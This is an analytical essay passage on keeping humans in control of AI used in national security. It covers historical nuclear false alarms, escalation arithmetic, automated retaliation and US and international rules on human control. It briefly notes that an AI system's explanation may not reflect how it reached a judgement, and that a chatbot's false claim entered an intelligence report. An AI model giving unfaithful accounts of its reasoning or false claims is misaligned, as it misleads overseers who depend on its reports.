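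Chismon considers automated AI defence too immature to rely on, though the NCSC is building a system called Cyber Shield that would use AI agents to find and fix weaknesses in government networks and critical infrastructure. The agency suggests judging each automated action by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. Disconnecting one office laptop is low risk on all five criteria, while disconnecting a server that controls substations is high risk on at least impact and criticality. The power company would gain much of the speed of automation by automating only the laptop disconnection, and people would still make its most dangerous decisions.

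### Fast analysis and fast action

Advocates of decision advantage often promise both better-informed decisions and faster responses, though the two can conflict. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, for example, promised that AI would make decisions better informed and "allow rapid counter-actions to adversary actions".

Faster analysis can give leaders more time. Suppose satellite images show a rival moving missile launchers that will be ready to fire in 24 hours. If analysts need ten hours to interpret the images, leaders have 14 hours left to consult allies, telephone the rival and look for an innocent explanation. If software helps the analysts finish in one hour, leaders have 23 hours.

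Faster action can leave both a government and its rival less time to decide. Being able to carry out an order quickly is harmless in itself, and it lets a leader wait longer before giving one. But if a response follows a warning automatically, nobody has time to question the warning. And if the rival learns that it could lose its launchers within minutes, it has a reason to fire them early.

Leaders may also decide nine hours sooner instead of using the extra time to think, especially if they believe the rival has similar software. Whether faster analysis makes a crisis safer therefore depends on whether governments set aside the time it saves for deliberation.

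Ratcliffe's Venezuelan example supports the case for fast analysis more than the case for fast decisions. The soldiers had only four minutes, so the CIA had to have a clear picture ready before they landed. Nothing in his account suggests that anyone had to decide in that time whether to launch the raid.

### Judging a rival state

Critics object that the need for speed inside one's own network does not apply to judgements about another government. The power company can read its own server's logs and reconnect the machine if it has made a mistake, but a government judging a rival's intentions has no log to consult and cannot take back a strike. Chismon's tests are for network defence, but a public accusation, a military response or an automated attack on the intruder's own servers would do badly on predictability and reversibility.

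The data on speed also come largely from attacks by criminals, whereas escalation decisions are mainly about states. The spies in Mandiant's cases had usually been inside a network for months before anyone found them. Once investigators have found such an intruder, taking another week to decide what its government intended will often do little harm.

Supporters reply that governments suffer surprise attacks because they judge threats too late. The field of indications and warning exists to prevent this, and the commission wanted AI to improve it and to make predictive analysis "the new standard". In 1950, the American-led command in Korea could have halted its advance if it had realised a few weeks earlier that China would intervene.

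This reply is persuasive about warning but weaker on speed. The commanders in Korea held a mistaken belief about China's intentions, and software that processed the same reports faster might only have confirmed that belief sooner. An early judgement is also more likely to be wrong, since it rests on less evidence. It is most useful when it leads to steps a government can reverse, such as putting staff on alert, moving ships out of range or asking the rival for an explanation.

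A better example for supporters is a saboteur who may spend months inside a power grid but need only seconds to cause a blackout. Defenders who find one have good reason to cut off the affected machines immediately, but officials can still take a week to establish who sent the saboteur and decide what to do about it.

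## The case for keeping judgements about escalation slow and human

A government can take a week to decide how to respond to a saboteur in its power grid, but not to missiles on a screen. Nuclear warning is therefore the hardest case for people who want judgements about escalation to stay slow and human, but it also gives them their best evidence. Between 1979 and 1983, computers in both the United States and the Soviet Union reported attacks that were not happening, and officers had minutes to decide whether to believe the warnings.

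James Johnson, a scholar of nuclear strategy, makes the argument in his book *AI and the Bomb* (2023). In Payne's summary, Johnson holds that shorter decision times and opaque machine reasoning could undermine the careful signalling that keeps nuclear rivals from war. Daryl Kimball directs the Arms Control Association, a Washington group that campaigns for limits on nuclear weapons. He writes in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) that AI-enabled warfare will "compress the time available for meaningful human judgment".

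Others worry about conventional forces. The physicist Jürgen Altmann and the political scientist Frank Sauer argued in the journal *Survival* in 2017 that autonomous weapons facing each other at close range could start and escalate an exchange of fire before any commander understood why. After meeting Chinese officials and defence scholars, the American analyst Gregory Allen reported in 2019 that some of them also feared AI would make unintended escalation more likely.

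This view still allows a good deal of software. In *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, a speech to Nobel laureates, Kimball (2026) accepted that AI might assist early warning, provided that it stays physically disconnected from the authority to launch. He and the others object to a short path from a machine's judgement to an act that nobody can undo.

### Less time to doubt an alarm

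When an alarm sounds, a duty officer has to protect her forces in case the attack is real, and she has to find out whether it is. Finding out takes longer, because she needs evidence that did not come from the machine that raised the alarm. If she must respond before that evidence arrives, she can only act on the alarm or ignore it. Faster missiles leave her less time, and so does software that starts a response on its own.

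On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America, showed a mass Soviet missile raid. Test software simulating an attack had somehow fed into the live display. The same picture appeared at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the nuclear bombers and land-based missiles. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), ten fighters took off, and so did the president's airborne command post, without the president aboard.

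Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the false alarm of November 9, 1979 to President Carter in a memo included in *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979). NORAD's display showed more than 200 missiles coming from submarines, and its staff could not tell at first that the raid was false. But SAC and the Pentagon also had direct lines to the satellites and radars, and within sixty seconds officers there noticed that these were working normally and had detected nothing. An emergency conference judged the attack spurious in less than six minutes, and no nuclear-armed aircraft went on alert. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives the time NORAD took to become confident as eight minutes. In both accounts, people needed several minutes to be sure the alarm was false, and software authorized to respond in the first minute would have responded to a test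 before they had finished checking.

On 26 September 1983, the Soviet warning system indicated that five American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on duty, decided that the computer was wrong and did not report an attack to his superiors. "I had a funny feeling in my gut," he later told The Washington Post, in an account held by the National Security Archive. He also reasoned that nobody starts a war with only five missiles. He could relax only about 23 minutes later, when the missiles would have landed.

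The only information Petrov used from the warning system was its count of five missiles. The rest of his reasoning was a belief about how Americans would fight, which could have been wrong because a small first salvo might have been aimed at the Soviet leadership. People under pressure do misjudge such things, as the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes did in 1988 when they shot down an Iranian airliner. It is also too strong to say that Petrov alone prevented a nuclear war. In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) say only that a report up the chain could have led to immediate retaliation. His superiors could also have doubted the report, though they would have had less time.

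At four in the morning on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon telephoned William Odom, an army officer on the White House staff, about a missile apparently launched from a submarine. Odom (1979) wrote in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* that a radar indicated "with high confidence" that the missile would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. The radar had in fact picked up an old rocket body falling out of orbit. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) recounts that Odom told his superior the call was "chilling" and made him wonder how to use the four or five minutes that remained.

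The following June, Odom proposed a remedy in *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies*. He argued that American war plans resembled the German and Russian plans of 1914 because nobody could reverse them once they had begun. He wanted forces and leaders able to survive a very large attack, so that a president could answer "at a time of our choosing" and not in the five or ten minutes that NORAD could provide. This is still the most practical way to slow the decision down, but it means that if the alarm is real, the president waits while the missiles land.

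### Reasoning that nobody can inspect

Odom wrote that memo after another false alarm. At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a screen at SAC showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States, and eighteen seconds later it showed more. SAC's staff called NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. The duty controller still ordered bomber crews to board their aircraft and start the engines, because bombers on the ground are easy to destroy. The screen cleared and then showed land-based missiles. According to a fact sheet circulated by Brzezinski (1980), Carter's national security adviser, the president's airborne command post taxied into position for take-off, and its counterpart in the Pacific took off.

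Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) found in *Recent False Alerts From the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* that all the command posts had concluded within minutes that the data were false. The satellites and radars had detected nothing, the reported launches followed no logical pattern, and different command posts were seeing different numbers. The cause was a faulty chip that cost 46 cents. To test its lines, NORAD constantly sent out a message in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go, and the chip had been replacing some of the zeros with 2s. Three days later, engineers reproduced the fault, which caused another false alert, and the bomber crews started their engines again.

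Robert Gates, who later ran the CIA, told a story that probably belongs to the first of these nights. He wrote that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to tell him that 250 Soviet missiles were coming, then called back to say 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to hit back. He was a minute from telephoning Carter, who would have had between three and seven minutes to decide, when Odom called again to say that other warning systems showed no launches. Gates blamed exercise tapes, and the story is usually dated to November 1979, but the hour and the 2s in the missile counts fit June 1980 better. The National Security Archive also quotes Odom saying that he monitored the Pentagon's "eerie" conference call that June night.

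The officers who rejected these alarms had simple evidence to compare. Suppose they had instead received one figure, an 85% chance of attack, from an AI system that combines satellite, radar and intercept data. Inspecting the billions of numbers inside the model would tell an officer little about where the figure came from. If she asked the system to explain, it would write a fluent answer that might not describe how it reached the figure. She also couldn't check the satellite data against the radar data if she saw only the combined result.

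The last problem matters most. In 1979 and 1980, the command posts could tell that NORAD's computer was wrong without understanding how it worked, because they had separate lines to the sensors. An agency could therefore use an opaque model fairly safely if it kept a separate feed and people who knew how to read it. The danger grows when all the sources feed into one system. Kimball cites a warning from Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led the Pentagon's AI centre, that using AI to merge many sources into one picture may give leaders false confidence in that picture.

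A model can also mislead people who understand it perfectly well. The Soviet programme RYAN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack", included a computer model and watched for signs that the United States was planning to strike first. According to a declassified 1990 report by a US intelligence advisory board, the model weighed some 40,000 pieces of data and scored Soviet strength against an American score fixed at 100. Soviet leaders felt safe at 60 or above, and by 1984 the score had reportedly fallen to 45. Its output never indicated a launch, only that the Soviet Union was becoming weak enough to attack. Citing the same report, Schwartz and Horowitz explain that the Soviets fed the model selected data that tended to confirm what they already believed about American aggression.

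The human reporting in RYAN had the same fault. Moscow gave its intelligence officers abroad a list of signs of war to look for, such as lights burning late in government offices. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, later said that his colleagues did not believe an attack was coming but reported these signs because headquarters had asked for them. Headquarters took the reports as confirmation and asked for more.

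In November 1983, NATO rehearsed the use of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer. Soviet leaders feared that it was cover for a real attack, and their forces fuelled and armed nuclear-capable aircraft. Historians still dispute how close this came to war. The episode is a difficult case for the argument that slow judgement is safer, because Soviet officials had days to think about the exercise and years to think about RYAN.

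### Two systems reacting to each other

During Able Archer, one side took the other's rehearsal as a warning sign. Journalists had raised the same danger in 1980, when they asked the Pentagon what would happen if Soviet duty officers saw American crews starting their engines, raised their own alert, and set off a chain reaction. An unnamed official could not rule it out. "I hope they have as secure a system as we do," he said, according to the National Security Archive.

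A little arithmetic shows how such a reaction grows. Suppose one country sends 100 drones to a border, and each side answers whatever it perceives with 1.2 times as much. The second country sends 120, the first raises its force to 144, and so on. After *n* responses the force is 100 × 1.2ⁿ:

| Response | Drones | One response a day | One response a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 120 | Day 1 | Minute 1 |
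| 4th | 207 | Day 4 | Minute 4 |
| 7th | 358 | Day 7 | Minute 7 |
| 10th | 619 | Day 10 | Minute 10 |

Two countries can escalate a conflict even if neither is aggressive. If each means only to match the other's last act but overestimates that act by a fifth, the tenth response will be about six times as large as the first act.

The number of drones in each response is the same at any speed, but speed determines whether anyone has time to interrupt the escalation. At the slower pace, the force has doubled by day four, and a minister may well ask why and telephone the other capital. If that call leads one side to respond just once with half of what it sees, the tenth response is 258 drones instead of 619, even if both sides then return to their earlier pattern of response. When responses come every minute, the force doubles before anyone can arrange the call.

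Automation does not always cause escalation. If both sides answer at 0.8 times what they perceive, ten responses shrink the force to about 11 drones, and a designer can also cap the software's response. But neither side controls the result alone. If one side answers at 1.5 times and its cautious rival at 0.8, the force still grows by a fifth with each full exchange, because 1.5 × 0.8 is 1.2. The rival would have to answer at less than two-thirds to shrink the force, and it may not know that, since governments keep such settings secret.

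The usual real example is the "flash crash" of 2010. Schwartz and Horowitz note that automated trading systems wiped about a trillion dollars off the American stock market within minutes. The market recovered, but a bombed city would not. There is no well-documented military equivalent, so the case for this mechanism relies more on analogy and arithmetic than the case for the others does. Language models that play national leaders, as in Payne's simulated crises, may also behave quite differently from a fixed multiplier.

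Able Archer shows how a person can keep one side's alert from raising the other's. When Leonard Perroots, an American air force general in Germany, learned that Soviet forces were raising their readiness, he advised against raising American readiness. The advisory board concluded in 1990 that officers had made the right choice by instinct rather than because they had been told how frightened the Soviets were.

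### Threats that cannot be called back

Leaders may also give up control deliberately to make their threats more believable. A threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe, since the country that carries it out will probably suffer retaliation. Thomas Schelling compared the problem to a game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. Handing a launch decision to a computer could work the same way.

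The Soviet Union partly automated nuclear retaliation in the 1980s with a system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand". If its sensors detected nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and it could not reach the leadership, it passed the authority to launch to a few officers in a bunker, who still made the final decision.

Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether full automation makes a threat more effective. They asked people in Britain to imagine that Russia invades Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. Every participant read a vague warning from Vladimir Putin against using missiles or strike aircraft to help Estonia, then an explicit threat to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO did so. In one version of the threat, Putin kept control of the decision, while in the other an AI system would launch automatically as soon as Russian sensors detected missiles or strike aircraft. The table compares the automated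 threat with the human-controlled one.

| Effect of automating the threat | 800 members of the public, 2023 | 117 Members of Parliament, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance that Russia would carry it out | 12.3 points higher | No significant difference |
| Willingness to defy it | 20% strongly opposed, against 10.9% | Support about 9 points lower |
| Perceived chance of accidental nuclear use | Over 13 points higher | No significant difference |

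A second public sample of about 1,060 people read a milder text that no longer said a computer would make the final decision. They also found the automated threat more credible, but were not significantly less willing to defy it.

The politicians put the chance of a launch at just under 40% in both versions, but they were less willing to take the risk when a machine was in charge. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians were less sure of their estimate for the machine, because nobody can bargain with a computer, or that they thought backing down from one would be easier to justify.

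Answering a questionnaire is very different from sitting in a cabinet during a war. The participants also read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was switched on, which a real government would struggle to prove to its enemies. The gain for the side making the threat looks modest, but it is large enough to tempt a government that is losing. Schwartz and Horowitz do not recommend that any state seek that gain.

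The faults of June 1980 show the danger of automating retaliation. SAC could safely start its bombers' engines because it could tell the crews to switch them off again. *False Alarm on Soviet Missile Attack* (Bartholomew, 1980), a State Department memo, reassured the secretary of state that the computer worked only as a "burglar alarm" and played no direct role in decisions to retaliate. If a government lets its warning system launch weapons automatically, as in the Estonian scenario, a few stray 2s could be enough to launch one. The threat impresses an enemy because nobody can stop the launch, but this also means that nobody could stop one triggered by a false alarm.

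### The objection that people caused these crises

People were to blame for much of what went wrong. Soviet officials fed their own fears into RYAN. After the alarm of November 1979, Brown assured Carter that new testing rules had eliminated the possibility of a repeat. Four months later, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980), test data entered the warning system as real twice in two days, the second time because an operator in Australia put a switch in the wrong position. Staff caught both errors quickly and no forces reacted. In a June memo, published by the National Security Archive, Brown told Carter that the latest alarms "weaken further my confidence in the computer system".

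Optimists add that AI could make warning more accurate, reducing false alarms and missed attacks. History partly supports them. Better software might have recognised the falling rocket body in October 1979 or the false launches that Petrov saw. In the false alarms of November 1979 and June 1980, the sensors correctly detected no missiles, and this calmed everyone down. Accurate sensing therefore supports slow judgement, because it gives people a reason to wait. It is hard to build, however, because there has never been a nuclear missile attack from which a model could learn.

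Better sensors would have helped less with RYAN, because the Soviets misjudged American intentions. AI might still help. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) observe in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that it could be less prone to the emotions and mental shortcuts that lead people to misread a rival. They also quote Johnson's warning that training on human data risks "baking the biases of states and designers" into weapon systems, and RYAN already had that flaw more than forty years ago.

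The good record of human judgement also rests on fewer cases than it seems to. Hart and Goldwater counted 147 conferences about possible threats to North America between January 1979 and June 1980. Only four led to the next level of alarm, and none to the last, which would have brought in the president. Four correct decisions in peacetime are weak evidence of what tired officers would do during a war. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, has argued that the same false alarms could have ended far worse if they had coincided with a political crisis or a Soviet missile test.

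The senators also asked whether the controllers would have recognised a real attack during the "air of confusion" in the command posts after the June alarm. They still recommended that the military keep judging whether the country is under attack separate from responding. A government that follows this advice can use the fastest software available for the assessment and still leave the response to people.

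## The case for machine advice and human decision, and the rules that express it

Most governments say they already use software to find and sort information and make suggestions, while a person decides and answers for the decision. This arrangement suits officials partly because they can adopt AI quickly without appearing to give up control, but there is also a serious argument for it.

### Why divide the work

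Machines can handle far more material than people can. In the power company case, software could compare the contractor's login with every other login from the past five years, and with thousands of intrusions elsewhere, before an analyst opened the file.

The claim that people judge intent and consequences better than machines is weaker than it sounds. These judgments matter because telling a spy from a saboteur may depend on whether the suspected government is about to open trade talks it would not want to spoil, and choosing a response depends on how that government would react to a public accusation by the United States. But American commanders misread China's intentions in 1950, and Soviet officials misread NATO's for years. Language models can also discuss motives, and they may become better at it than most analysts.

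The argument from responsibility holds even if machines become more accurate than people. A parliament can question a minister who orders a strike, voters can remove her, and a rival government can telephone her. Because she will have to defend the decision afterwards, she has a reason to ask for evidence before making it. But this argument depends on the person deciding having enough time and information to reject the machine's advice, since an officer with thirty seconds and a single score can take the blame for a decision that the software in effect made.

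Chris McGuire, who worked on nuclear arms control at the State Department and later served in the White House, applies the same division to nuclear weapons. In the ChinaTalk interview *Nukes and AI*, he called it "profoundly wrong" to keep AI out of nuclear command systems altogether, because AI would greatly improve early warning. He said the decision to use the weapons must stay with the president. Pranay Vaddi, a former arms control official at the National Security Council, added that faster detection might give a president more time to decide.

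### What practitioners think

The best evidence of opinion inside the American security establishment is a survey by the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports the answers of 111 people surveyed between 30 April and 15 July 2026, 87% of whom had served or were serving in the US government. Their median government experience was ten years.

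One question asked which "red lines" the respondents would propose to prevent escalation or large-scale harm. They could choose several:

| Proposed limit | Share choosing it |
|---|---|
| Only humans may decide to use nuclear weapons | 96% |
| AI may not control nuclear command systems on its own | 89% |
| AI may not start military action that could trigger escalation between states | 70% |
| No autonomous cyber operations | 67% |
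| No autonomous escalation of an operation | 65% |
| No lethal autonomy without human authorisation | 56% |
| No AI in mass surveillance | 52% |

Nearly all practitioners agree about nuclear weapons, but a third did not choose a ban on autonomous cyber operations. Some of that third may have left the option blank because they thought other limits mattered more, rather than because they opposed a ban.

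Respondents also chose speed of response more than any other option (59%) when asked about the biggest gaps in defending against AI threats. But 62% ranked decision cycles too fast for human commanders among the top three risks of military AI. These answers are compatible if machines speed up the analysis and people still make the decisions, an arrangement many respondents described. One expected humans to supply "contextual understanding" and "wisdom" while machines "process massive amounts of information rapidly".

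These figures come from one professional circle and don't represent the whole security workforce. The institute recruited respondents through its contacts and their suggestions, and every respondent was based in the United States. It had support from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI. People who worry about AI were also probably more willing to spend up to 50 minutes answering questions about it. That bias is unlikely to explain the 96% figure, but it could easily explain the 56% figure.

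### American rules, before and after June 2026

In October 2024, the Biden administration turned the division of labour into rules for national security agencies. The White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) prohibited some uses of AI outright. One was removing a human "in the loop" for "actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Another was producing and circulating intelligence reports "based solely on AI outputs without sufficient warnings" to the reader.

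The second rule was narrow. It let an agency issue a report that no person had written, provided the report carried a warning label, and the word "solely" narrowed the rule further. In the spring of 2026, a chatbot's false claim about a Chinese ship's cargo reached the military in an intelligence report. If the analyst who used the chatbot had written even part of that report from other sources, it would not have needed a label.

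A second list, below the prohibitions, covered "high-impact" uses, which agencies could adopt only with safeguards. They had to test the system in realistic conditions, train its operators, guard against overreliance and make particular people accountable. The list included using AI as the only means of producing finished intelligence and, more broadly, using AI output as "a principal basis" for any decision that could create significant risks to national security.

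The framework is almost certainly no longer in force. On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which "rescinds and replaces" the Biden memorandum NSM-25 "and associated guidance". The framework counts as associated guidance because it was written to carry out NSM-25. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) described the old memorandum as outdated and said it burdened the adoption of AI with "ideological mandates".

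The new memorandum has no public list of prohibited uses comparable to the old one. It forbids agencies to use AI for censorship, ideological bias or unlawful surveillance, and it requires them to adopt systems that are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". A system that a person can watch and stop would meet that definition, so the text requires human supervision (a human "on the loop") but not necessarily human approval of each action (a human "in the loop"). Commanders and agency heads "shall remain responsible and accountable" for meeting legal obligations on privacy and civil liberties.

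For the intelligence agencies, the memorandum is now the governing presidential policy on AI. It required agency heads to bring their rules into line with it and gave officials 90 days to write a governance policy for national security systems and a classified annex. Some of the old restrictions may therefore survive in the annex, where the public cannot read them. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the privacy group EPIC, objects that the memorandum gives agencies little guidance on protecting rights and does not replace the old framework's prohibitions and minimum safeguards. That criticism fits the public text. The annex could answer part of it, but safeguards kept secret do little to reassure people outside the government.

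The nuclear promise has firmer support, because it also appears in other documents. In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, Congress made it US policy that the use of AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The statute is narrower than the framework was, because it covers the execution of the president's decision but not the information on which the president bases it. In July 2026, as Tkeshelashvili and colleagues recount, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved language barring AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but left out a separate proposal to keep AI out of nuclear targeting.

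Other weapons come under a Pentagon directive on autonomy. According to the Department of Defense's summary, the 2023 version requires designs that let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". "Appropriate" may mean approving each shot or deciding beforehand where and when a weapon can fire. The June memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argues that the update should tighten the definitions, since different groups use "autonomous weapons" differently.

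### The promises of seven nuclear powers

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have endorsed human control over nuclear weapons in some form. Israel and North Korea are the exceptions. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects the statements, and their wording differs a good deal:

| State | Operative words | Where |
|---|---|---|
| United States | a human "in the loop", both when officials inform the president's decision and when they carry it out | Report to the 2026 review of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty |
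| Britain | "human political control of our nuclear weapons" | Defence AI strategy, 2022 |
| France | "human control and involvement" for critical actions | Joint paper with Britain and the United States, 2022 |
| Russia | human judgement must "play a decisive role" | Report to the 2026 treaty review |
| China | humans "take the ultimate responsibility" | Arms control white paper, 2025 |
| India | decisions "will remain under human control" | Statement in Geneva, 2026 |
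| Pakistan | supports "meaningful human control" over decisions to use the weapons | Submission to the United Nations |

The American, British and French wording covers the most, because their 2022 paper includes actions critical to *informing* a decision as well as those that carry it out. A broad reading would include the software used to tell a president whether missiles are coming, while a narrow one would require only that a person pass the warning on. Nobody has published a test for which actions are "critical". Russia's wording would allow a machine to play a large part as long as a person plays the decisive one, and China's wording on responsibility could fit a system that a person only set up.

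*Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI–nuclear nexus* (2025), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), finds that states share no definition of "human in the loop" or even of "human control". Some states may prefer to leave the terms undefined. Russia has opposed including "meaningful human control" in international agreements on military AI, arguing that the phrase has no clear meaning in international law.

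McGuire told ChinaTalk that when he proposed the American pledge at the White House in 2021, Defense Department officials thought it odd and asked why anyone would let AI make such a decision. He believes it got into the 2022 nuclear review with little notice because they had "bigger fish to fry". If so, the pledge was easy to make because it gave up nothing the military wanted at the time.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

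In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". American officials had sought such a statement for about two years. Vaddi considers it a win that both governments included the same sentence in their accounts of the meeting, but he would not call it an agreement. The statement is much shorter than the American pledge and does not mention warning or advice. Neither country promised to show the other how it would comply.

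The two governments went further in 2026, though how far is unclear. After a summit in September, the United States announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported his remark in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026), but noted that no written statement from the talks contained that agreement. In China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", the columnist Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

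If Bessent described the talks correctly, the understanding is far wider than the 2024 one because it covers every military decision made with AI, not only nuclear ones. It is also much vaguer, since a person who chose a drone's targets a month before an attack was still "involved" in it. Without a written text, each government can remember a different promise, and neither can easily accuse the other of breaking it.

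### The power company case under these rules

If the intrusion at the power company happened today, the memorandum's general requirement for reliable and controllable AI would apply to national security agencies' software at every step. The table below shows whether any of the public rules described above specifically requires a person to make or approve the judgement.

| Step | Does a rule require a person? | Closest rule |
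|---|---|---|
| Collection | No | Limits on unlawful surveillance |
| Triage | No | None specific to it |
| Assessment | No | Warning label on AI-only reports, rescinded in June 2026 |
| Attribution | No | Safeguards for "high-impact" uses, rescinded in June 2026 |
| Choice of response | Yes, for nuclear weapons | Nuclear pledges; by office, the president and senior officials decide the rest |
| Containment on the company's network | No | Official advice |
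| Cyber operation abroad | No | Safeguards for self-rewriting malicious software, rescinded in June 2026 |

The rules reserve the final decision in the worst case for a person, but they cover very little of what leads up to it. For example, one program could draft the judgement that a foreign state is probably preparing an attack on the grid, and another could shorten it. No public rule would require a person to check that the shortened version still included the word "probably".

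The 2016 directive on cyber incidents gives the FBI the lead on attribution, but it does not state how much of the judgement the bureau may leave to software. A program might report that the intruder's rented server matches one used by a foreign military unit, and that match might become the government's finding with little further work. Under the old framework, an agency would have had to test the software and train its operators before making such a match a principal basis for retaliation. None of the other American rules came closer to covering attribution.

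Neither the rules for weapons nor the rules for software cover cyber countermeasures. The Department of Defense's 2023 directive, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, excludes cyberspace capabilities. It would govern a US missile fired at the building that housed the intruder's server, but not a US program sent to destroy the server. The old framework had partly filled this gap by requiring safeguards for malicious software that allows AI to rewrite code "automatically and without human oversight" in ways that risk uncontrolled spread or damage to critical infrastructure. Leaders normally approve operations on foreign networks, under largely secret procedures. But two-thirds of the practitioners surveyed wanted a firm limit on autonomous cyber operations, and the public rules contain none.

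The company may fully automate disconnecting its own machines. This is a smaller problem than the others because a mistake mostly harms the company and its customers, and engineers can reconnect a server.

### Necessary but insufficient

Kimball's Arms Control Association has campaigned for the human-in-the-loop principle for years, yet in its *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations* (2026) he calls the principle necessary but "woefully insufficient". The objection is that a promise about who decides does not make the information that person receives any more accurate. A president who launched missiles because an AI system wrongly reported an attack would still be keeping the promise made by every state in the table above.

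Others have reached the same conclusion in different ways. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* draws on interviews with 32 experts, which raised the concern that new technology could corrupt the information people use to make decisions. The 42 practitioners who answered the survey's nuclear questions were also more worried about bad advice than about sabotage. Asked for their top three risks, 62% included mistaken or ambiguous AI recommendations, and the same share included automation bias under time pressure. One wrote that operators "have no reliable way to independently confirm" an AI-generated input in the time available.

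Simple forms of AI already work in early-warning sensors, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons*, and the nuclear command system has more than 200 components to which more AI could be added. A sensor that filters out signals affects a president's choice well before any person is involved.

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that the pledges address the wrong danger. It contends that no government is likely to let a machine decide to launch, but that AI makes people more likely to start a nuclear war, partly through arms races and miscalculation. The first claim is too confident. The Soviet Union came close to automatic retaliation with Perimeter, and a weak state that fears losing its leaders in a first strike has a reason to go further. The false alarms of 1979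 and 1980 support the second claim, because bad data reached people who had full control.

Defenders of the principle can answer that it was only meant as a minimum. It rules out one disastrous design, and a government that has accepted it may find the next restriction easier to discuss. The value of the whole arrangement still depends on whether people catch the machine's errors in practice.

### Firebreaks

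The Arms Control Association, the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab and a European network of former officials and experts are working together to develop safeguards. The European Leadership Network's *Firebreaks* describes the project, which is named after the strips of cleared land that stop a forest fire from spreading. Its premise is that work on remedies has so far been "tentative and scattershot". The partners set out to write a menu of specific safeguards, test them in tabletop exercises for the United States and then ask experts on other nuclear powers whether they would work elsewhere.

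Kimball has described several of the safeguards he wants in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*:

- automatic blocks inside command systems that stop AI-enabled actions from leading to nuclear escalation
- regular reports by military officials on how they use AI in nuclear operations
- independent audits
- an end to war plans that call for prompt nuclear retaliation

Unlike the pledges, the automatic block does not depend on a tired officer noticing a mistake. In June 1980, for example, a block could have withheld NORAD's false warning unless a satellite or radar had also reported a launch. This works only if the sensors' feeds stay separate.

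Blocks could also wrongly stop a real warning, a risk the military will take seriously. As Vaddi explained, designers of nuclear weapons want them never to go off without authority and always to work when a president gives the order. A block that stopped a real warning would fail the second requirement. Engineers can reduce that risk by letting a senior officer override the block, but then the safeguard depends on human judgement again.

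A less contentious measure is the "fail-safe review", in which a country searches its own nuclear systems for ways they could malfunction or mislead. Such a review might have found the flaw in NORAD's test messages before it caused the false alarms of 1980. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* called in September 2026 for every nuclear-armed state to conduct a new one that accounts for AI.

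### The objection that nobody can check

Sceptics reply that stricter rules between rivals would be worthless because neither side could verify the other's compliance. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, compare this problem with missile inspection. A 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart with a detector that measured neutrons from their warheads. No comparable instrument can show that an AI system will behave safely, and researchers who study the internal workings of models have not yet produced evidence that experts on both sides would accept.

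Inspection would be difficult even with a perfect instrument, because a government would have to open its most secret computers to a rival and could install different software after the inspectors left. It is just as hard to confirm that a human is in the loop, since an inspector could see an officer at a desk without learning whether her approval was necessary or whether she ever refused it.

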